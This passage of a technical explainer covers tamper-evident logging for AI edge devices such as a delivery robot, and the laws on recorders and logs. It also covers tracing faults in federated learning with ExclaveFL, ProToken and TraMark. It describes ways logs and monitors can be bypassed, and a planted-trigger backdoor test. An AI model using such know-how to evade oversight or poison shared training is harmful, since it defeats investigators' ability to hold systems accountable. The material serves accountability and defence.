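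This secures the detector's input but not its output, because the detector will usually run outside the enclave on a faster processor. The company's software could report a result that the detector never produced. Running the detector inside the enclave would prevent that, but would probably make it much slower. A simpler check is to add a second recording point at the motor controller, so that the log at least contains what the wheels did. Wiring can't protect against someone holding a photograph of an empty pavement in front of the lens. The robot needs a different kind of sensor for that, such as radar, and an inspector who looks for disagreements between it and the camera.

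Missing events are harder to deal with. *Agent Flight Recorder*, the 2026 design for logging software agents, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals. It protects the events that reach the recorder, but if someone suppresses one event within a batch, the log does not show it.

Numbering log entries reveals missing events only if the numbers come from a point that the company's software can't bypass. If the camera numbers its own frames, for example, a jump from frame 41,200 to frame 41,215 shows that 14 frames are missing, or 1.4 seconds at ten frames a second. Numbers that the enclave assigns on arrival can't reveal an event that never reached it. Logging at a fixed rate, even when nothing is happening, also makes interruptions in logging noticeable.

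The motor controller could also refuse any command that arrives without a receipt from the enclave. *Agent Flight Recorder* proposes something similar as future work. All of an agent's actions would pass through a gateway inside an enclave, and an outsider could use attestation to check that the gateway was running the published code. A stolen attestation key or any route around the gateway would defeat this scheme. The gateway may be harder to bypass on a robot than on a software agent, since a robot can move only through its motors. The designer would have to exempt braking, because a robot should never wait for a receipt before it stops.

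The company can also set the main operating system's clock to any time, which matters if a human supervisor went off duty five minutes before the collision. The enclave therefore needs its own timer that only counts up. Cheap quartz timers commonly drift by around 20 parts per million, or 1.7 seconds a day, so the timer needs occasional correction from an outside source.

The city can narrow down when a log entry was written without trusting any clock on the robot. Suppose the city sends the robot a fresh random number at noon, the robot logs it, and at one o'clock the robot sends back its latest hash. Every entry between the two must date from that hour, because nobody could have known the number before noon and the hash fixes everything written before one. If the robot is out of contact for six hours, the period widens to six hours, and the inspector has to rely on the timer to date entries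 within it.

### One decision, field by field

The idea of an accident recorder for robots goes back to 2017, when Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed an "ethical black box". They argued that robots should carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder to continuously record sensor data and the relevant parts of the robot's internal state. For a small device, the practical question is how little of this data an investigator needs.

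One decision by the delivery robot might need the following fields. The sizes are illustrative.

| Field | Example | Bytes |
|---|---|---|
| Entry number and camera frame number | Entry 88,412; frame 41,215 | 16 |
| Time | Enclave timer, plus the last time confirmed from outside | 16 |
| Model fingerprint | Hash of the detector's weights | 32 |
| Input fingerprint | Hash of the camera frame | 32 |
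| Output and action | Pedestrian 3.1 m ahead, 94% confidence; braking proposed; brakes applied | 16 |
| Limits in force | Top speed 6 km/h; energy limit, version 4 | 8 |
| Human override | None; supervisor 17 on duty | 8 |

That makes 128 bytes per decision. At ten decisions a second, the robot would write about 111 MB a day before the logger added tags and encryption.

The model fingerprint identifies the detector, and the device's signature on each block of entries identifies the robot. Neither is enough to predict how the detector will behave, because the same weights can give different outputs for the same input (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026, *AI Identity*).

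It is worth separating the proposed action from the one that took place. If the detector called for braking and the brakes failed, the investigation should turn to the brakes. *Agent Flight Recorder* makes the same separation in its eight fields, which cover:

- the proposed action, the rules that a checker applied to it, and any human approval
- the command that ran and its effects
- the information and code that the agent used
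- any other agent that delegated the task

The design leaves out the model's written reasoning, partly because it varies between providers and versions. Fixed fields like these would be more useful in the robot's log than free text. In a simulated incident, a text search for safety checks returned 79 results, only one of them relevant, while a search by field returned just the relevant one. The comparison slightly favors the design, because the researchers chose the questions themselves and compared it with plain text logs.

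"None" in the override field could mean that a supervisor watched the robot and saw no reason to step in, or that the supervisor was away. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) argues that logs of inputs, outputs and errors are not enough for high-risk work shared by people and AI. It attributes many serious failures to confusion about who is responsible or whether anyone is exercising oversight. For the robot, that means logging each request for help, when it appeared on a supervisor's screen, and when the supervisor answered. These events are rare, so logging them would take up almost no space.

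### Full pictures or fingerprints?

An input hash proves only that a frame supplied later is the one the enclave received. If the company has deleted the frame, the hash is of little use, so an investigator could have an accurate log of hashes but no frames to examine.

Storing every frame is unrealistic. Uncompressed frames at ten a second would take up about 5.4 terabytes a day. Video compressed to 4 megabits a second would take up 43 gigabytes a day, which is feasible to keep for a few days but not for six months. Compression also changes the image, so the saved copy won't match a hash of the original, and the detector may give a different result on it. One solution is to compress each frame first, hash the compressed version, and run the detector on the image decompressed from it. The detector's input loses some quality, but an investigator can rerun the detector on exactly the same image.

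Saving the exact input may not be enough for a replay. Agents of the kind Otsuka and colleagues discuss often generate text partly at random. A pedestrian detector usually involves no randomness, but different chips can round numbers differently, and a detector that tracks people from frame to frame depends on earlier frames. The record should therefore include the software version, any memory carried over from previous frames, and the starting value of any random number generator. A chip that always runs the same fixed sequence of steps, as NorthPole does, would make replay easier.

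A sensible compromise is to keep the last 30 seconds of compressed video, about 15 MB, and overwrite it continuously unless a collision, hard braking or a human override locks the clip. The detector must not be the only trigger, since a detector that fails to recognize wheelchairs will not flag a near miss with one. A bump sensor can register impacts but not near misses. The enclave could also save one frame in a thousand at random, which would give an auditor some chance of noticing people the detector regularly fails to detect. At 200 kilobytes a frame, this would take another 173 MB a day.

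Recording hashes instead of raw data usually protects privacy, since a hash of a street scene reveals nothing useful about the people in it. But if a field can contain only "adult" or "child", anyone can hash both words and see which matches. Fields with such guessable values need encryption or a secret random value mixed in before hashing.

Hashes also make it possible to delete pictures without breaking the log. *Agent Flight Recorder* encrypts sensitive content, stores it separately, and chains only small records that contain the content's hash. Destroying the decryption key makes the content unreadable while the chain stays valid. A careless implementation could delete a single event's key but keep the higher-level key that generates the keys for the whole batch, which would leave the content recoverable. The paper leaves open whether destroying keys satisfies data protection law.

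### When the model learns in use

If the robot adjusts its own weights as it drives, its log will soon be full of fingerprints of models that no longer exist, which can't be used to replay an accident.

An obvious way to record a model that changes during use is to save snapshots, but these can miss the version involved in an accident. For a detector with a million one-byte weights, hourly snapshots take up only 24 MB a day, but the model running during a collision at 2.50 pm might differ from both the 2 pm and the 3 pm copies. Snapshots every minute would narrow the gap but take up 1.4 GB a day.

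The robot could instead save one snapshot and then log each change to the weights. If 2,000 weights change every minute, and each entry needs three bytes for the weight's position and one for its new value, the log grows by 8 kilobytes a minute, or 11.5 MB a day. This takes less storage than hourly snapshots and is more precise. But if more than a quarter of the weights change in a minute, a full snapshot is smaller than that minute's log entries. The log also needs to show the order of updates and decisions, so that an investigator can rebuild the model as it stood just before the collision.

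This works on chips that store weights as digital numbers and let software read them. Kashif and colleagues warn that updates on some neuromorphic chips are hard to record, freeze or reproduce because they happen in analogue form or deep in event-driven circuits. Even a snapshot of such a chip may be only approximate.

As a substitute, they propose a summary figure that never exposes the weights. Many neuromorphic chips, they say, can raise a one-bit flag whenever a learning rule updates a synapse, which is a connection with a weight. The chip samples the flags at regular intervals and computes

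weight-change ratio = weights changed during the time window ÷ all weights

In the example above, 2,000 changes among a million weights give a ratio of 0.002 for each minute. If the robot moves to a snowy district and 150,000 weights change in a minute, the ratio rises to 0.15. Kashif and colleagues interpret a low, steady ratio as a sign that the model is mostly frozen. They interpret a spike as a sign of adaptation, a change in the surroundings or possible tampering, and say the system could then slow or isolate the model. They suggest no threshold and report no test of the idea.

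The ratio takes few resources to log and is probably worth recording, but a low value could easily reassure people who should be worried, because the ratio counts changes without regard to their importance. Suppose the robot brakes when a score exceeds 0.5, and the last step multiplies the evidence for a pedestrian by a single weight. With evidence of 0.7 and a weight of 0.9, the score is 0.63 and the robot brakes. If that weight falls to 0.6, the score is 0.42 and the robot does not brake. The ratio for that change is one in a million, which would be hard to notice among the routine updates. Conversely, 150,000 tiny adjustments might not visibly affect the robot's behaviour.

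A robot can also replace its whole model even if the ratio is always low. If it changes 0.002 of its weights each minute, and different ones each time, it will have altered every weight after 500 minutes, or a little over eight hours. Measuring the distance from the certified weights, instead of from those a minute earlier, would reveal this drift.

The claim about tampering is the weakest part, because the flags respond to the learning rule and an attacker who writes new weights straight into memory may not raise any. Hashing the weights at regular intervals would catch that attack on a frozen model, but a learning model's hash also changes during normal learning. The enclave would therefore have to replay the logged updates and check that they produce the weights now in memory.

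None of these measurements shows whether the robot still recognises pedestrians. To check, it could run a fixed set of test pictures each time it charges, log the score and return to the last approved snapshot if the score falls. Better still, it could learn only while charging and keep its weights frozen on the street. Each day's work would then have a single fingerprint, which would remove most of the difficulty. The robot would adapt more slowly, which is presumably acceptable for a grocery robot but perhaps not for a medical implant that has to follow a patient's changing heart rhythm.

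### Recorders that the law already requires in cars

Recording rules are further along for cars than for other edge devices. UN Regulation 157, adopted in 2020 for cars that can keep their own lane and distance, requires a data storage system for automated driving. It records when the driving system switches on or off, prompts the driver to take over, starts an emergency manoeuvre, detects a collision or has a serious fault. Each entry has a date and a time accurate to within a second.

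Such a record can show whether the driver or the car was in control at the moment of impact. It does not contain camera frames or the detector's outputs, so it can't show whether the car detected a pedestrian. As adopted, the regulation leaves the retention period to national law and lets new entries overwrite the oldest. It requires protection against manipulation, such as anti-tampering design, but does not require an enclave.

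China's mandatory standard GB 44497-2024, which took effect on 1 January 2026, also requires a recorder in automated vehicles. The recorder must capture the vehicle's surroundings and the state of the driving system, and the standard sets requirements for data security and crash survival. This is closer to what Winfield and Jirotka proposed.

### What EU law requires of other devices

Europe's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems in general to allow the automatic recording of events throughout their lifetime, according to the European Commission's *Article 12* page. The logs must help to identify risks and substantial modifications, support monitoring after sale, and let the organisation using the system monitor its operation. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a guide from a German electrical engineering association, calls the record-keeping requirements strict. They are strict in that a maker can't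 opt out of logging, but according to a guide from aai-institute, the Act does not specify which data to record.

The exception is remote biometric identification, such as a street camera that matches faces. Its log must include at least the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. Because the law requires the input itself, a hash may not be enough.

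Under Articles 19 and 26(6) of the Act as adopted in 2024, providers and deployers must each keep the logs under their control for a suitable period of at least six months. The provider develops the system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer uses it. Other laws, particularly data protection law, can change that period. Article 12 does not mention enclaves, signatures or tamper evidence, so an ordinary text file could meet its wording.

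These duties do not yet apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include remote biometric identification, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products, such as medical devices, covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I. The artificialintelligenceact.eu page *Article 12* shows the same dates. Late technical standards were one reason for the delay. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, lists only one published harmonised standard for high-risk AI, and it concerns quality management, so makers still have no official standard for logging.

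The amendment also includes a grace period: a company that lawfully sells even one unit of a heart implant before August 2028 can keep selling identical implants without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. An implant without a log could stay on sale for years. The Commission may also limit Articles 12 and 19 where a product's own safety law protects people equally well, and has until 2 August 2027 to specify the cases.

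The delivery robot probably counts as machinery, and the amendment also stopped the AI Act's high-risk requirements from applying directly to machinery. The Commission must instead write matching requirements into the European Union's Machinery Regulation of 2023, and they must apply by 2 August 2028. The requirements to be matched include Articles 12 and 19 but not Article 26. So the robot's maker will face an equivalent of the six-month rule, but the amendment does not guarantee one for the delivery company, which is likely to hold the log. Unless the Commission adds one, or the robot also falls under Annex III, the city may have to make log retention a condition of its permit.

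The Machinery Regulation's logging rules are more specific than the AI Act's. They become mandatory on 20 January 2027, according to the *Guide to the Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2023) by Pilz, a maker of safety equipment. The regulation requires a machine to be able to identify its safety software at any time, and a model fingerprint would work well for this. The machine must also collect evidence of any intervention in that software, legitimate or not, and keep a log of safety software versions for five years after each upload.

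Machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" and some autonomy must also record data on safety-related decisions and keep it for one year. At 128 bytes an entry, a year of the robot's records takes up about 40 GB. The wording clearly covers a robot that learns on the street, but it is less clear whether it covers one with a frozen detector, and a company that wanted to avoid the expense could argue that it doesn't.

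The version log has the opposite weakness, because it covers only uploaded software and would miss a detector that changes its own weights. The duty to collect evidence of modified software may fill the gap, but the regulation does not specify how much learning counts as a modification. The AI Act has a similar problem. Its definition of "substantial modification" excludes changes that the maker planned for in the original safety assessment, so a maker who declares in advance that the robot will learn could exclude many later changes. Even so, the law requires machinery to prevent any change to its own rules that could create a hazard, including while it is learning.

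The Machinery Regulation requires more hardware protection than the AI Act, but it lets the maker choose the method and does not require an enclave. Safety-critical software and data must be "adequately protected against accidental or intentional corruption", and so must hardware that gives access to that software. The regulation does not clearly extend this protection to decision records, which are evidence about safety but are not needed for the robot to operate safely. A maker could reasonably put the detector inside an enclave and keep the log of its actions in an ordinary file.

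## How can a fault be traced across many devices and training partners?

A log inside one robot covers only that robot. If the robot's detector overlooked a wheelchair, the city will want to stop every other robot that runs the same detector, and the company will want to know which training made the detector worse. Federated traceability covers both tasks, which have little in common. Finding the robots is a matter of keeping records, and most of the tools needed are already in everyday use elsewhere. Finding the training behind a fault is still a research problem, and several of the methods conflict with the privacy protection that federated systems are often meant to provide.

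### Which version ran on which device

Tracing starts with an identity for each device. The maker fixes a key pair in the chip, and a registry matches the public key to a serial number and an owner. The registry needs updating over time. For example, when a repair shop replaces a robot's main board, the robot's key changes too, so someone has to record that both keys belonged to the same robot.

Each release of the detector also needs an identity, so the company signs a statement that gives the version number, the training run and the hash of the finished file. Compiling one detector for two types of chip produces two different files, so the statement must list both hashes. When a robot attests to the hash of the file it loaded, the city can look up the version.

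If the company keeps all these lists, however, it can add a release that the inspector never saw, or remove one after an accident. Such changes are hard to hide in a **transparency log**, a public, append-only list whose entries anyone can check with short proofs. Chrome and Safari generally reject a website's security certificate unless public logs of this kind have accepted it.

The short proofs come from a Merkle tree, a more general version of the tree of hashes that could summarise a single robot's log. In a log covering four robots, A to D, each robot might have an entry such as "robot A, release 12, 3 March". The log's operator hashes each entry, then hashes A's result together with B's and C's together with D's. The operator hashes those two results together to get the root, then signs and publishes it. To prove that A's entry is in the tree, the operator supplies only B's hash and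 the combined hash for C and D. The inspector hashes A's entry, hashes the result together with B's hash, then hashes that together with the combined hash for C and D, and compares the answer with the published root. If anyone had changed one character of A's entry, the two roots would differ.

Doubling the number of devices adds one level to the tree and one hash to the proof. A fleet of 1,048,576 devices (2²⁰) therefore needs an inclusion proof of 20 hashes. At 32 bytes each, the hashes take up 640 bytes, or 1,280 if the software writes them as text. Sending the hash of every device's entry instead would take 33.6 MB. A similar short proof shows that today's tree contains all of yesterday's entries unchanged.

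An inclusion proof shows that an entry exists, but the city may also want proof that one doesn't, for example that robot 4,711 never reported an unapproved release. If the entries are sorted by device number, two neighbouring entries prove that there is no entry between them. A public list of patients and their implants' software would reveal private medical information, so the public tree for such devices would contain hashes mixed with secret random values, and only the inspector would get the details.

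Google's Android keyboard already uses a check of this kind. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes phones that upload training data only after confirming that a public transparency log lists both the software guarding the data and the rules for how the data may be used. Similarly, a robot could install a new detector only if such a log lists it.

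### Offline devices and conflicting records

A robot can check a new release without a connection, because the company can send the inclusion proof and the signed root with the update. But it needs a connection to learn of a recall. If 3% of those 1,048,576 devices are out of contact on the day of a recall, about 31,000 will keep running the bad version. The company could give each release an expiry date, so that a robot stops using it after 30 days without a renewal. A grocery robot can wait at the depot, but a heart implant has to keep working, so its maker would have to accept a longer period of uncertainty about whether the implant is running a recalled version.

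Reports from devices arrive late too. An offline robot can't respond to the city's fresh random number, so the public log shows only the version the robot had at last contact. Once the robot reconnects, its enclave log can fill the gap. If the robot is lost before then, the gap will probably remain.

The company's database may sometimes list release 13 for a robot that attests to release 12, most likely because an update failed or the robot went back to the older version after a crash. Unless someone has forged it, the attestation is better evidence of what ran, but an investigator would also want the database because it shows what the company tried to install.

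The problem is more serious if the log's operator shows different trees to different parties. The city might receive a tree with only approved releases, while the robots receive one with an extra release. Every proof would be valid for its own tree, but comparing the roots would reveal the difference. Two conflicting roots signed by the operator are strong evidence against the operator.

To ensure that the roots are compared, independent witnesses can sign each root after checking that it extends the last one they signed. Suppose robots accept a root only with signatures from three of five witnesses. Two conflicting roots would need six signatures between them, so at least one witness must have signed both. If the robots require four signatures, at least three witnesses must have signed both. The signatures don't show which of the two trees is correct, so an investigator would still have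 to determine that from the devices' own records.

### A signed record of each training step

If four delivery companies train a shared detector, each on its own footage, their federated-learning software will often keep some record of who took part. In *Multi-center End-to-End Medical Data Mining with FL-Net*, Süwer, Klemm and colleagues (2026) checked whether 14 frameworks keep approvals, versions, participating sites and resulting models traceable. By their own criteria, six did so fully, seven partly and one not at all. They judge that their own system, FL-Net, meets the requirement too, and plan to test it in ten hospitals in nine countries. They also cite a review of 612 studies, of which only 5.2% concerned clinical applications in practice, so such records have probably settled few real disputes.

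Records like these mostly depend on each partner reporting honestly. A company that promised to train on a year of footage could use only a month of it to save money and still appear as a full participant. To address this, *ExclaveFL* (Guo, Paverd and colleagues, 2026) uses hardware that signs a record of every training step.

They consider ordinary enclaves poorly suited to the job. Standard attestation measures the software when it starts, often before the training data has arrived, so it can't verify what happens later. It also depends on secrets in the enclave's memory, and researchers have repeatedly extracted such secrets through side channels, which are indirect clues such as timing. A company that extracted the key for its enclave's secure connection could send any update and still appear genuine.

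The alternative is an **exclave**, which prevents outsiders from altering the code and data inside it but does not keep them secret. The only secret is a signing key stored in a separate security processor, so a company can read everything in its own exclave without being able to forge anything.

Every step that affects the model runs in an exclave, including cleaning the data, training, adding privacy noise and averaging the updates. After each step, the security processor signs a record containing a hash of the code, hashes of the inputs and hashes of the outputs. An auditor then links the records into a graph by matching hashes. If the output hash in company A's last record also appears among the inputs of the averaging step, A's update arrived unchanged. Various kinds of cheating would show up in the graph:

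- Company B runs altered training code. The code hash isn't on the approved list.
- B replaces some footage after the third round. Its dataset hash changes from the fourth round onwards.
- The server leaves out company C. The averaging record has three inputs instead of four.
- Company D skips the step that removes faces. The dataset it trained on matches no output of that step.

The auditor needs only hashes and never sees any footage, which is a real advantage over the proof-of-training methods in Ansari's taxonomy.

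The measurements come from data-centre chips, with four clients training six fairly small models. ExclaveFL slowed training by 5% to 11% compared with no security at all, which the paper summarises as less than 12%. Training GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, took 11,897 seconds instead of 10,721, which adds about 20 minutes to a three-hour run. More than half of the extra time went on coordinating the separate virtual machines and moving the model between them. Signing a record takes about 4 milliseconds. Ordinary confidential virtual machines, which produce no such records, slowed training by 1% to 7%, so the records themselves add fairly little overhead.

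Auditing also takes little computing time. In a test with synthetic records for 100 clients and 1,000 rounds, an auditor's small virtual machine checked the signatures and built the graph in 19 seconds, and the records took up 162 MB. The time grows roughly in proportion to the number of clients. With 1,048,576 clients in every round, the same machine would need about 56 hours and 1.7 terabytes, though an auditor could divide the work among many machines.

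Guo and colleagues could not change AMD's proprietary firmware, so their prototype replaces the security processor with software that shares parts of the main chip with programs an attacker may control. The prototype is therefore not quite an exclave. They also do not cover physical attacks that extract the signing key, and they built nothing for edge chips. A robot that trained on the street would need its own separate signing processor. The delivery companies could avoid this by training at their depots, on servers like the ones in the tests.

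The records show what each company did but not how it affected the model, which is the main limitation for anyone investigating a fault. If all four ran approved code on the promised footage, the graph will show no problems, yet the detector may still overlook wheelchairs. ExclaveFL also isn't designed to detect footage poisoned before training. To look for the source of a fault, the companies could retrain the detector four times, leaving out a different company each time, and check when the fault disappears. They could use the dataset hashes from the records to prove that each company supplied the same footage as before. This is feasible with four companies, but probably not with a thousand robots, which would need a thousand extra runs.

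### Google's confidential federated computations

Google has put a related design into production, mainly to protect people's data. Eichner, Ramage and colleagues (2024), in *Confidential Federated Computations*, set out the architecture. In the current version for training, it works roughly like this:

1. A phone fetches a public key from a key service, which runs in enclaves on Google's servers. The phone checks that the public log lists the service's software.
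2. The phone checks that the log also lists the access policy, which specifies the programs that may process the data.
3. It encrypts the data, ties it to that policy and uploads it.
4. The key service gives the decryption key only to an enclave that attests to running a program in the policy.
5. The program combines data from many phones, adds random noise, and releases only the result.

The noise provides **differential privacy**, a mathematical limit on how much any one person's data can change the published result. All the enclaves run on AMD or Intel server processors in data centres, so the design doesn't depend on an enclave in the phone.

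*Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics* (Van Overveldt and Ramage, 2025) announced the first deployment in March 2025. Google used it to find new words for Gboard, its Android keyboard, in more than 900 languages, according to InfoQ (2025). In October 2025, *Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025) described a version for Recorder, an app that transcribes speech on Pixel phones. A language model inside an enclave sorts transcripts by topic, and Google sees only noisy totals. The transcripts come only from users who have turned on sharing.

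Those systems counted things, but Google Research's *Toward provably private learning from federated data*, posted on 2 October 2026, announced one that trains models. Gboard now uses it in production. Daly and colleagues report that it trains faster than the previous system, with better accuracy and stricter privacy limits that outsiders can check.

Unlike in ordinary federated learning, phones in the new system upload encrypted training data instead of changes to the model. This lets Google train models too large for a phone. Google's researchers had already redefined federated learning in 2024 so that it depends on who controls the data, not where the computation happens, though users may not see it that way.

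It also makes the server's work much easier to inspect. With the old system, an expert could reverse-engineer the software on a phone but could not verify what the server did. The access policy now contains the text of the training program and hashes of the software that runs it. All of this is public, so an auditor can examine it without a participating phone.

The key service also prevents a program from rolling back past its last published model. For example, if a program publishes a model every ten rounds and crashes during round 206, it may restart from the saved state of any round from 200 to 205. Restarting from round 195 would publish the round-200 model a second time with fresh noise, and comparing the two copies would reveal more than the privacy limit allows.

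The public log is useful for tracing faults but incomplete. It lists every program that was allowed to process the data, so an investigator can rule out all others. But the settings that operators supply while a program runs aren't public, and operators can also keep some processing of each user's data private. A badly chosen setting or a bug in the private step could easily be the reason a model got worse, and the log wouldn't show it. Nothing in the system identifies the phone from which the model learned something wrong, because differential privacy is designed to make that impossible.

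### Working backwards from the model's output

Some researchers try to infer who influenced a model from the model itself. For language models, *ProToken* (Gill, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) estimates which training participant contributed most to a piece of generated text.

The method relies on the fact that participants' models are usually combined by weighted average. Suppose companies A and B have equal amounts of data, and one weight is 0.2 in A's model and 1.0 in B's. The shared model's weight is then 0.6. For an input of 2, it computes 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, of which 0.2 comes from A and 1.0 from B, so B is responsible for most of the result in this example.

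A real model has far too many weights for such a calculation to be practical or informative everywhere, so ProToken looks at two layers in each of the model's last few blocks. For each generated token, it feeds the shared model's internal signals through each participant's version of those layers. It then weights the results by how strongly they affect the choice of that token:

score for participant i = sum over tokens and layers of ⟨hᵢ, g⟩

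Here hᵢ is the layer's output with participant i's weights, g measures how much the token's score would change if that output changed, and the brackets mean multiplying matching entries and adding the products. The participant with the highest score is the suspect. In tests of one layer at a time, average accuracy was 66% with the weighting by g and 36% without it.

The test of ProToken used a planted fault, so the right answer was known in advance. Two of six participants trained on examples in which a nonsense phrase always led to a refusal. When the shared model later produced that refusal, ProToken identified one of the two in 98.62% of cases, averaged over four models and four subject areas. A random guess would be right a third of the time. With 55 participants, 25 of them carrying the fault, ProToken was right in 92% of cases for one model and 95% for another. Identifying any one of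 the 25 counted as correct, so a random guess would be right 45% of the time.

A planted phrase is also about the easiest fault to trace, since it appears only in the culprits' data. A detector may overlook wheelchairs because none of the companies had enough footage of them, yet ProToken would still give one of them the highest score. Timing could also cause trouble, because the formula compares participants' models from a single round. If a company contributed bad data in round 3 and then left, everyone who trained afterwards started from a model already influenced by that data.

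ProToken works on language models, not pedestrian detectors, although Gill and colleagues had earlier developed related methods for image classifiers. It is also a form of post hoc interpretability, which Kashif and colleagues hoped to rely on less.

### Watermarks for leaked models and training data

A watermark is a hidden pattern that someone plants to recognise later. *Traceable Black-Box Watermarks for Federated Learning* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses watermarks to find out which participant leaked a copy of a shared model. Its system, TraMark, sends every participant a slightly different copy.

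The server trains normally for the first half of the rounds, then picks the 1% of weights closest to zero, which presumably matter least. It stops averaging those weights across participants and uses them to train each participant's copy to give a distinct response to certain inputs. For example, one participant's image classifier might learn a set response to handwritten threes, and another's to handwritten sevens. If a suspicious product appears on the market, the investigator can show it handwritten digits and see which ones trigger a response, without needing access to its weights.

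In the main tests, with ten participants and four image datasets, TraMark identified the right participant for 99.58% of the copies, equivalent to one failure in 240. The model's average accuracy on its intended task fell by 0.54 percentage points. The watermark generally survived when a leaker deleted 30% to 70% of the weights or trained the copy further. It needed enough room in the model and enough trigger images. With 50 trigger images per participant instead of 100, the success rate fell to 54%.

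Marking a copy took the server about 0.67 seconds per round. That is trivial for ten companies, but the same server would need around eight days per round for 1,048,576 devices. The different copies also complicate the bookkeeping described earlier, because every robot's detector would have its own hash and the city could no longer approve just one. The company could hash the shared 99% separately, but the city would then have to make sure that the remaining 1% never affects how the robot treats pedestrians.

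TraMark can identify who leaked a model but not who damaged it. *Watermark Robustness and Radioactivity May Be at Odds in Federated Learning* (Huang, Shao and Baluta, 2025) studies a method closer to fault tracing, which watermarks the training data. The watermark is a statistical pattern in the word choice of text generated by a language model. If another model trains on that text, traces of the pattern may remain in its predictions, a property known as radioactivity. A participant could use these traces to prove that its data had helped to train the shared model.

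In a simulation with 30 participants, two used watermarked text. When the server simply averaged all the updates, only one of the two watermarks tested remained detectable. In the clearest case, the probability of such a strong signal arising by chance was about 10⁻²⁴.

In a later experiment, the server filtered out unusual updates before averaging the rest. Updates from watermarked text looked unusual, and on average only 3.5% of them got past the filter in the basic test. The watermark signal disappeared, even when nine of the 30 participants used watermarks. A stronger watermark didn't help because it made the updates stand out more. The filtered models performed almost as well as the others, so a server operator who wanted to hide the origin of the data could do so with little loss of performance.

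The study covers two watermarks, one filter and models of at most 410 million parameters, and it assumes that the server knows what share of participants use watermarks, so its conclusion is tentative. The result is still worrying because filters of this type are a standard defence against sabotage. An honest server trying to block poisoned updates could unintentionally erase the evidence of who contributed what.

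### Why secure aggregation hides the culprit

ProToken, TraMark and the filter all need to examine each participant's update separately. Many federated systems prevent this because an update can reveal a lot about the participant's data. With secure aggregation, the server can recover only the total of the updates.

A simple version works with masks that cancel out. Suppose three robots want to change one weight by 5, 7 and −2. Each pair agrees on a secret number, which one robot adds and the other subtracts. If A and B share 40, A and C share 13, and B and C share 8, they send:

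- A: 5 + 40 + 13 = 58
- B: 7 − 40 + 8 = −25
- C: −2 − 13 − 8 = −23

The three numbers add up to 10, the true total, but none of them reveals anything useful about the robot that sent it. Real systems use very large random masks and can remove the leftover masks if a robot drops out halfway. If C is faulty and sends a change of −200, the server can detect that the total is wrong but cannot identify which robot caused the error.

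| Method | What it can establish | Must someone see individual updates? |
|---|---|---|
| ExclaveFL | Which steps each participant carried out | The auditor needs only hashes, but the averaging step sees the updates |
| ProToken | Who most influenced an output | Yes |
| TraMark | Who leaked a copy | Yes |
| Watermarked training data | Whether certain data shaped the model | No, but a filter that can see them may erase the mark |
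| FedPoP | That someone took part | No |

*FedPoP* (İşler, van Kempen and colleagues, 2025) was built to work with secure aggregation. Participants jointly sign the finished model and create secrets that let each of them prove later that they helped to train it. This adds 0.97 seconds to a round, and giving a proof takes about 0.06 seconds. But the proofs are anonymous, and nobody can link two proofs from the same participant. They would help someone claim a share of the profits but won't help the city find a culprit, who has no reason to volunteer a proof.

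Totalling updates over smaller groups partly solves the problem. For example, 100 robots could be assigned to a grid of ten rows and ten columns. The server receives a total for each row in one round and a total for each column in the next. If the totals for the fourth row and the seventh column both look wrong, the robot where they cross is the most likely source. This takes 20 totals and never exposes a single robot's update, although a total over ten robots protects each of them less than a total over 100. The method works only if the fault has one source and appears in both rounds.

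Another possibility is to keep the evidence sealed. Each robot could sign a hash of its update before masking it, then store the update itself. Guo and colleagues say that secure aggregation could be combined with ExclaveFL. ExclaveFL's records could then show that the robot masked the same update that it stored. After an accident, a court could order the companies to produce the updates, and the hashes would expose any substitute. For a detector with a million weights, an update of 4 MB per round adds up to 4 GB over 1,000 rounds, which fits on a cheap memory card. As with other logs, the weakness is that a company with something to hide could get rid of the card.

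### Can an enclave protect privacy and still find the source?

An enclave on the server would resolve only part of the conflict. It could examine every update individually, run something like ProToken, and release only the name of the participant responsible for the fault. Google's new system already replaces masks with enclaves, so the server side looks feasible.

In Google's design, the access policy is fixed before anyone uploads data, so it would have to include a tracing program from the start. Participants would need to agree in advance that they might be identified. The enclave must also still be able to read the data when the fault is discovered, perhaps months later. Google's key service tries to make uploads undecipherable after a set time, which protects privacy but could prevent a later investigation.

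Differential privacy causes a more basic difficulty. In the Recorder example, Google sets the privacy limit to 1, so one user's data can multiply the probability of any published result by at most about 2.7. Suppose a tracing program with the same limit would wrongly accuse robot 417 in 1% of cases if the robot's data were absent. It could then accuse robot 417 in at most about 2.7% of cases if that robot had caused the fault. Better hardware cannot change this, so a program that reliably names one participant has to be exempt from the limit.

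But the same limit also restricts the damage one participant can do. Differentially private training usually caps the size of each update before adding noise, so a single robot can't change the shared detector much. A serious fault would probably take many robots with the same problem, such as a fleet with badly mounted cameras.

Using an enclave this way also requires trusting it to keep secrets, which ExclaveFL avoids. Eichner and colleagues exclude physical attacks and side channels from their threat model, and Daly and colleagues acknowledge that current enclaves have known limitations. An exclave's records remain trustworthy even if an attacker can read its memory, but the same access to a tracing enclave exposes everyone's data.

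For the delivery companies, the best approach is probably to trace faults to a company while keeping individual robots hidden. If each of the four companies has 250 robots, secure aggregation within each fleet could produce one total per company each round. The server could compare those totals, filter them or run a ProToken-style analysis on them, and ExclaveFL-style records could cover the steps at each depot. Differential privacy for individual robots need not prevent this, because its protection weakens quickly as the group grows and is negligible for a group of 250. Once the city knew which company's training had caused the fault, it could require that company to search its own fleet.

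This works because companies are few and can be held responsible. With phone keyboards or home cameras, each participant is a household, so there is no partner company between the device and the shared model. The developer could still trace a fault to a large group, such as all cameras of one model or everyone who installed a certain update. That would be enough to find the cause of many ordinary faults, but not to identify one person who had deliberately fed the system bad data.

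## How could an energy limit be built into a chip?

Logs and traces help after an accident, whereas an energy limit acts while the device is running. Phones and laptops already limit their chips' power, but limiting power is different from limiting energy, and limiting one can increase the other.

### Power, energy and energy per inference

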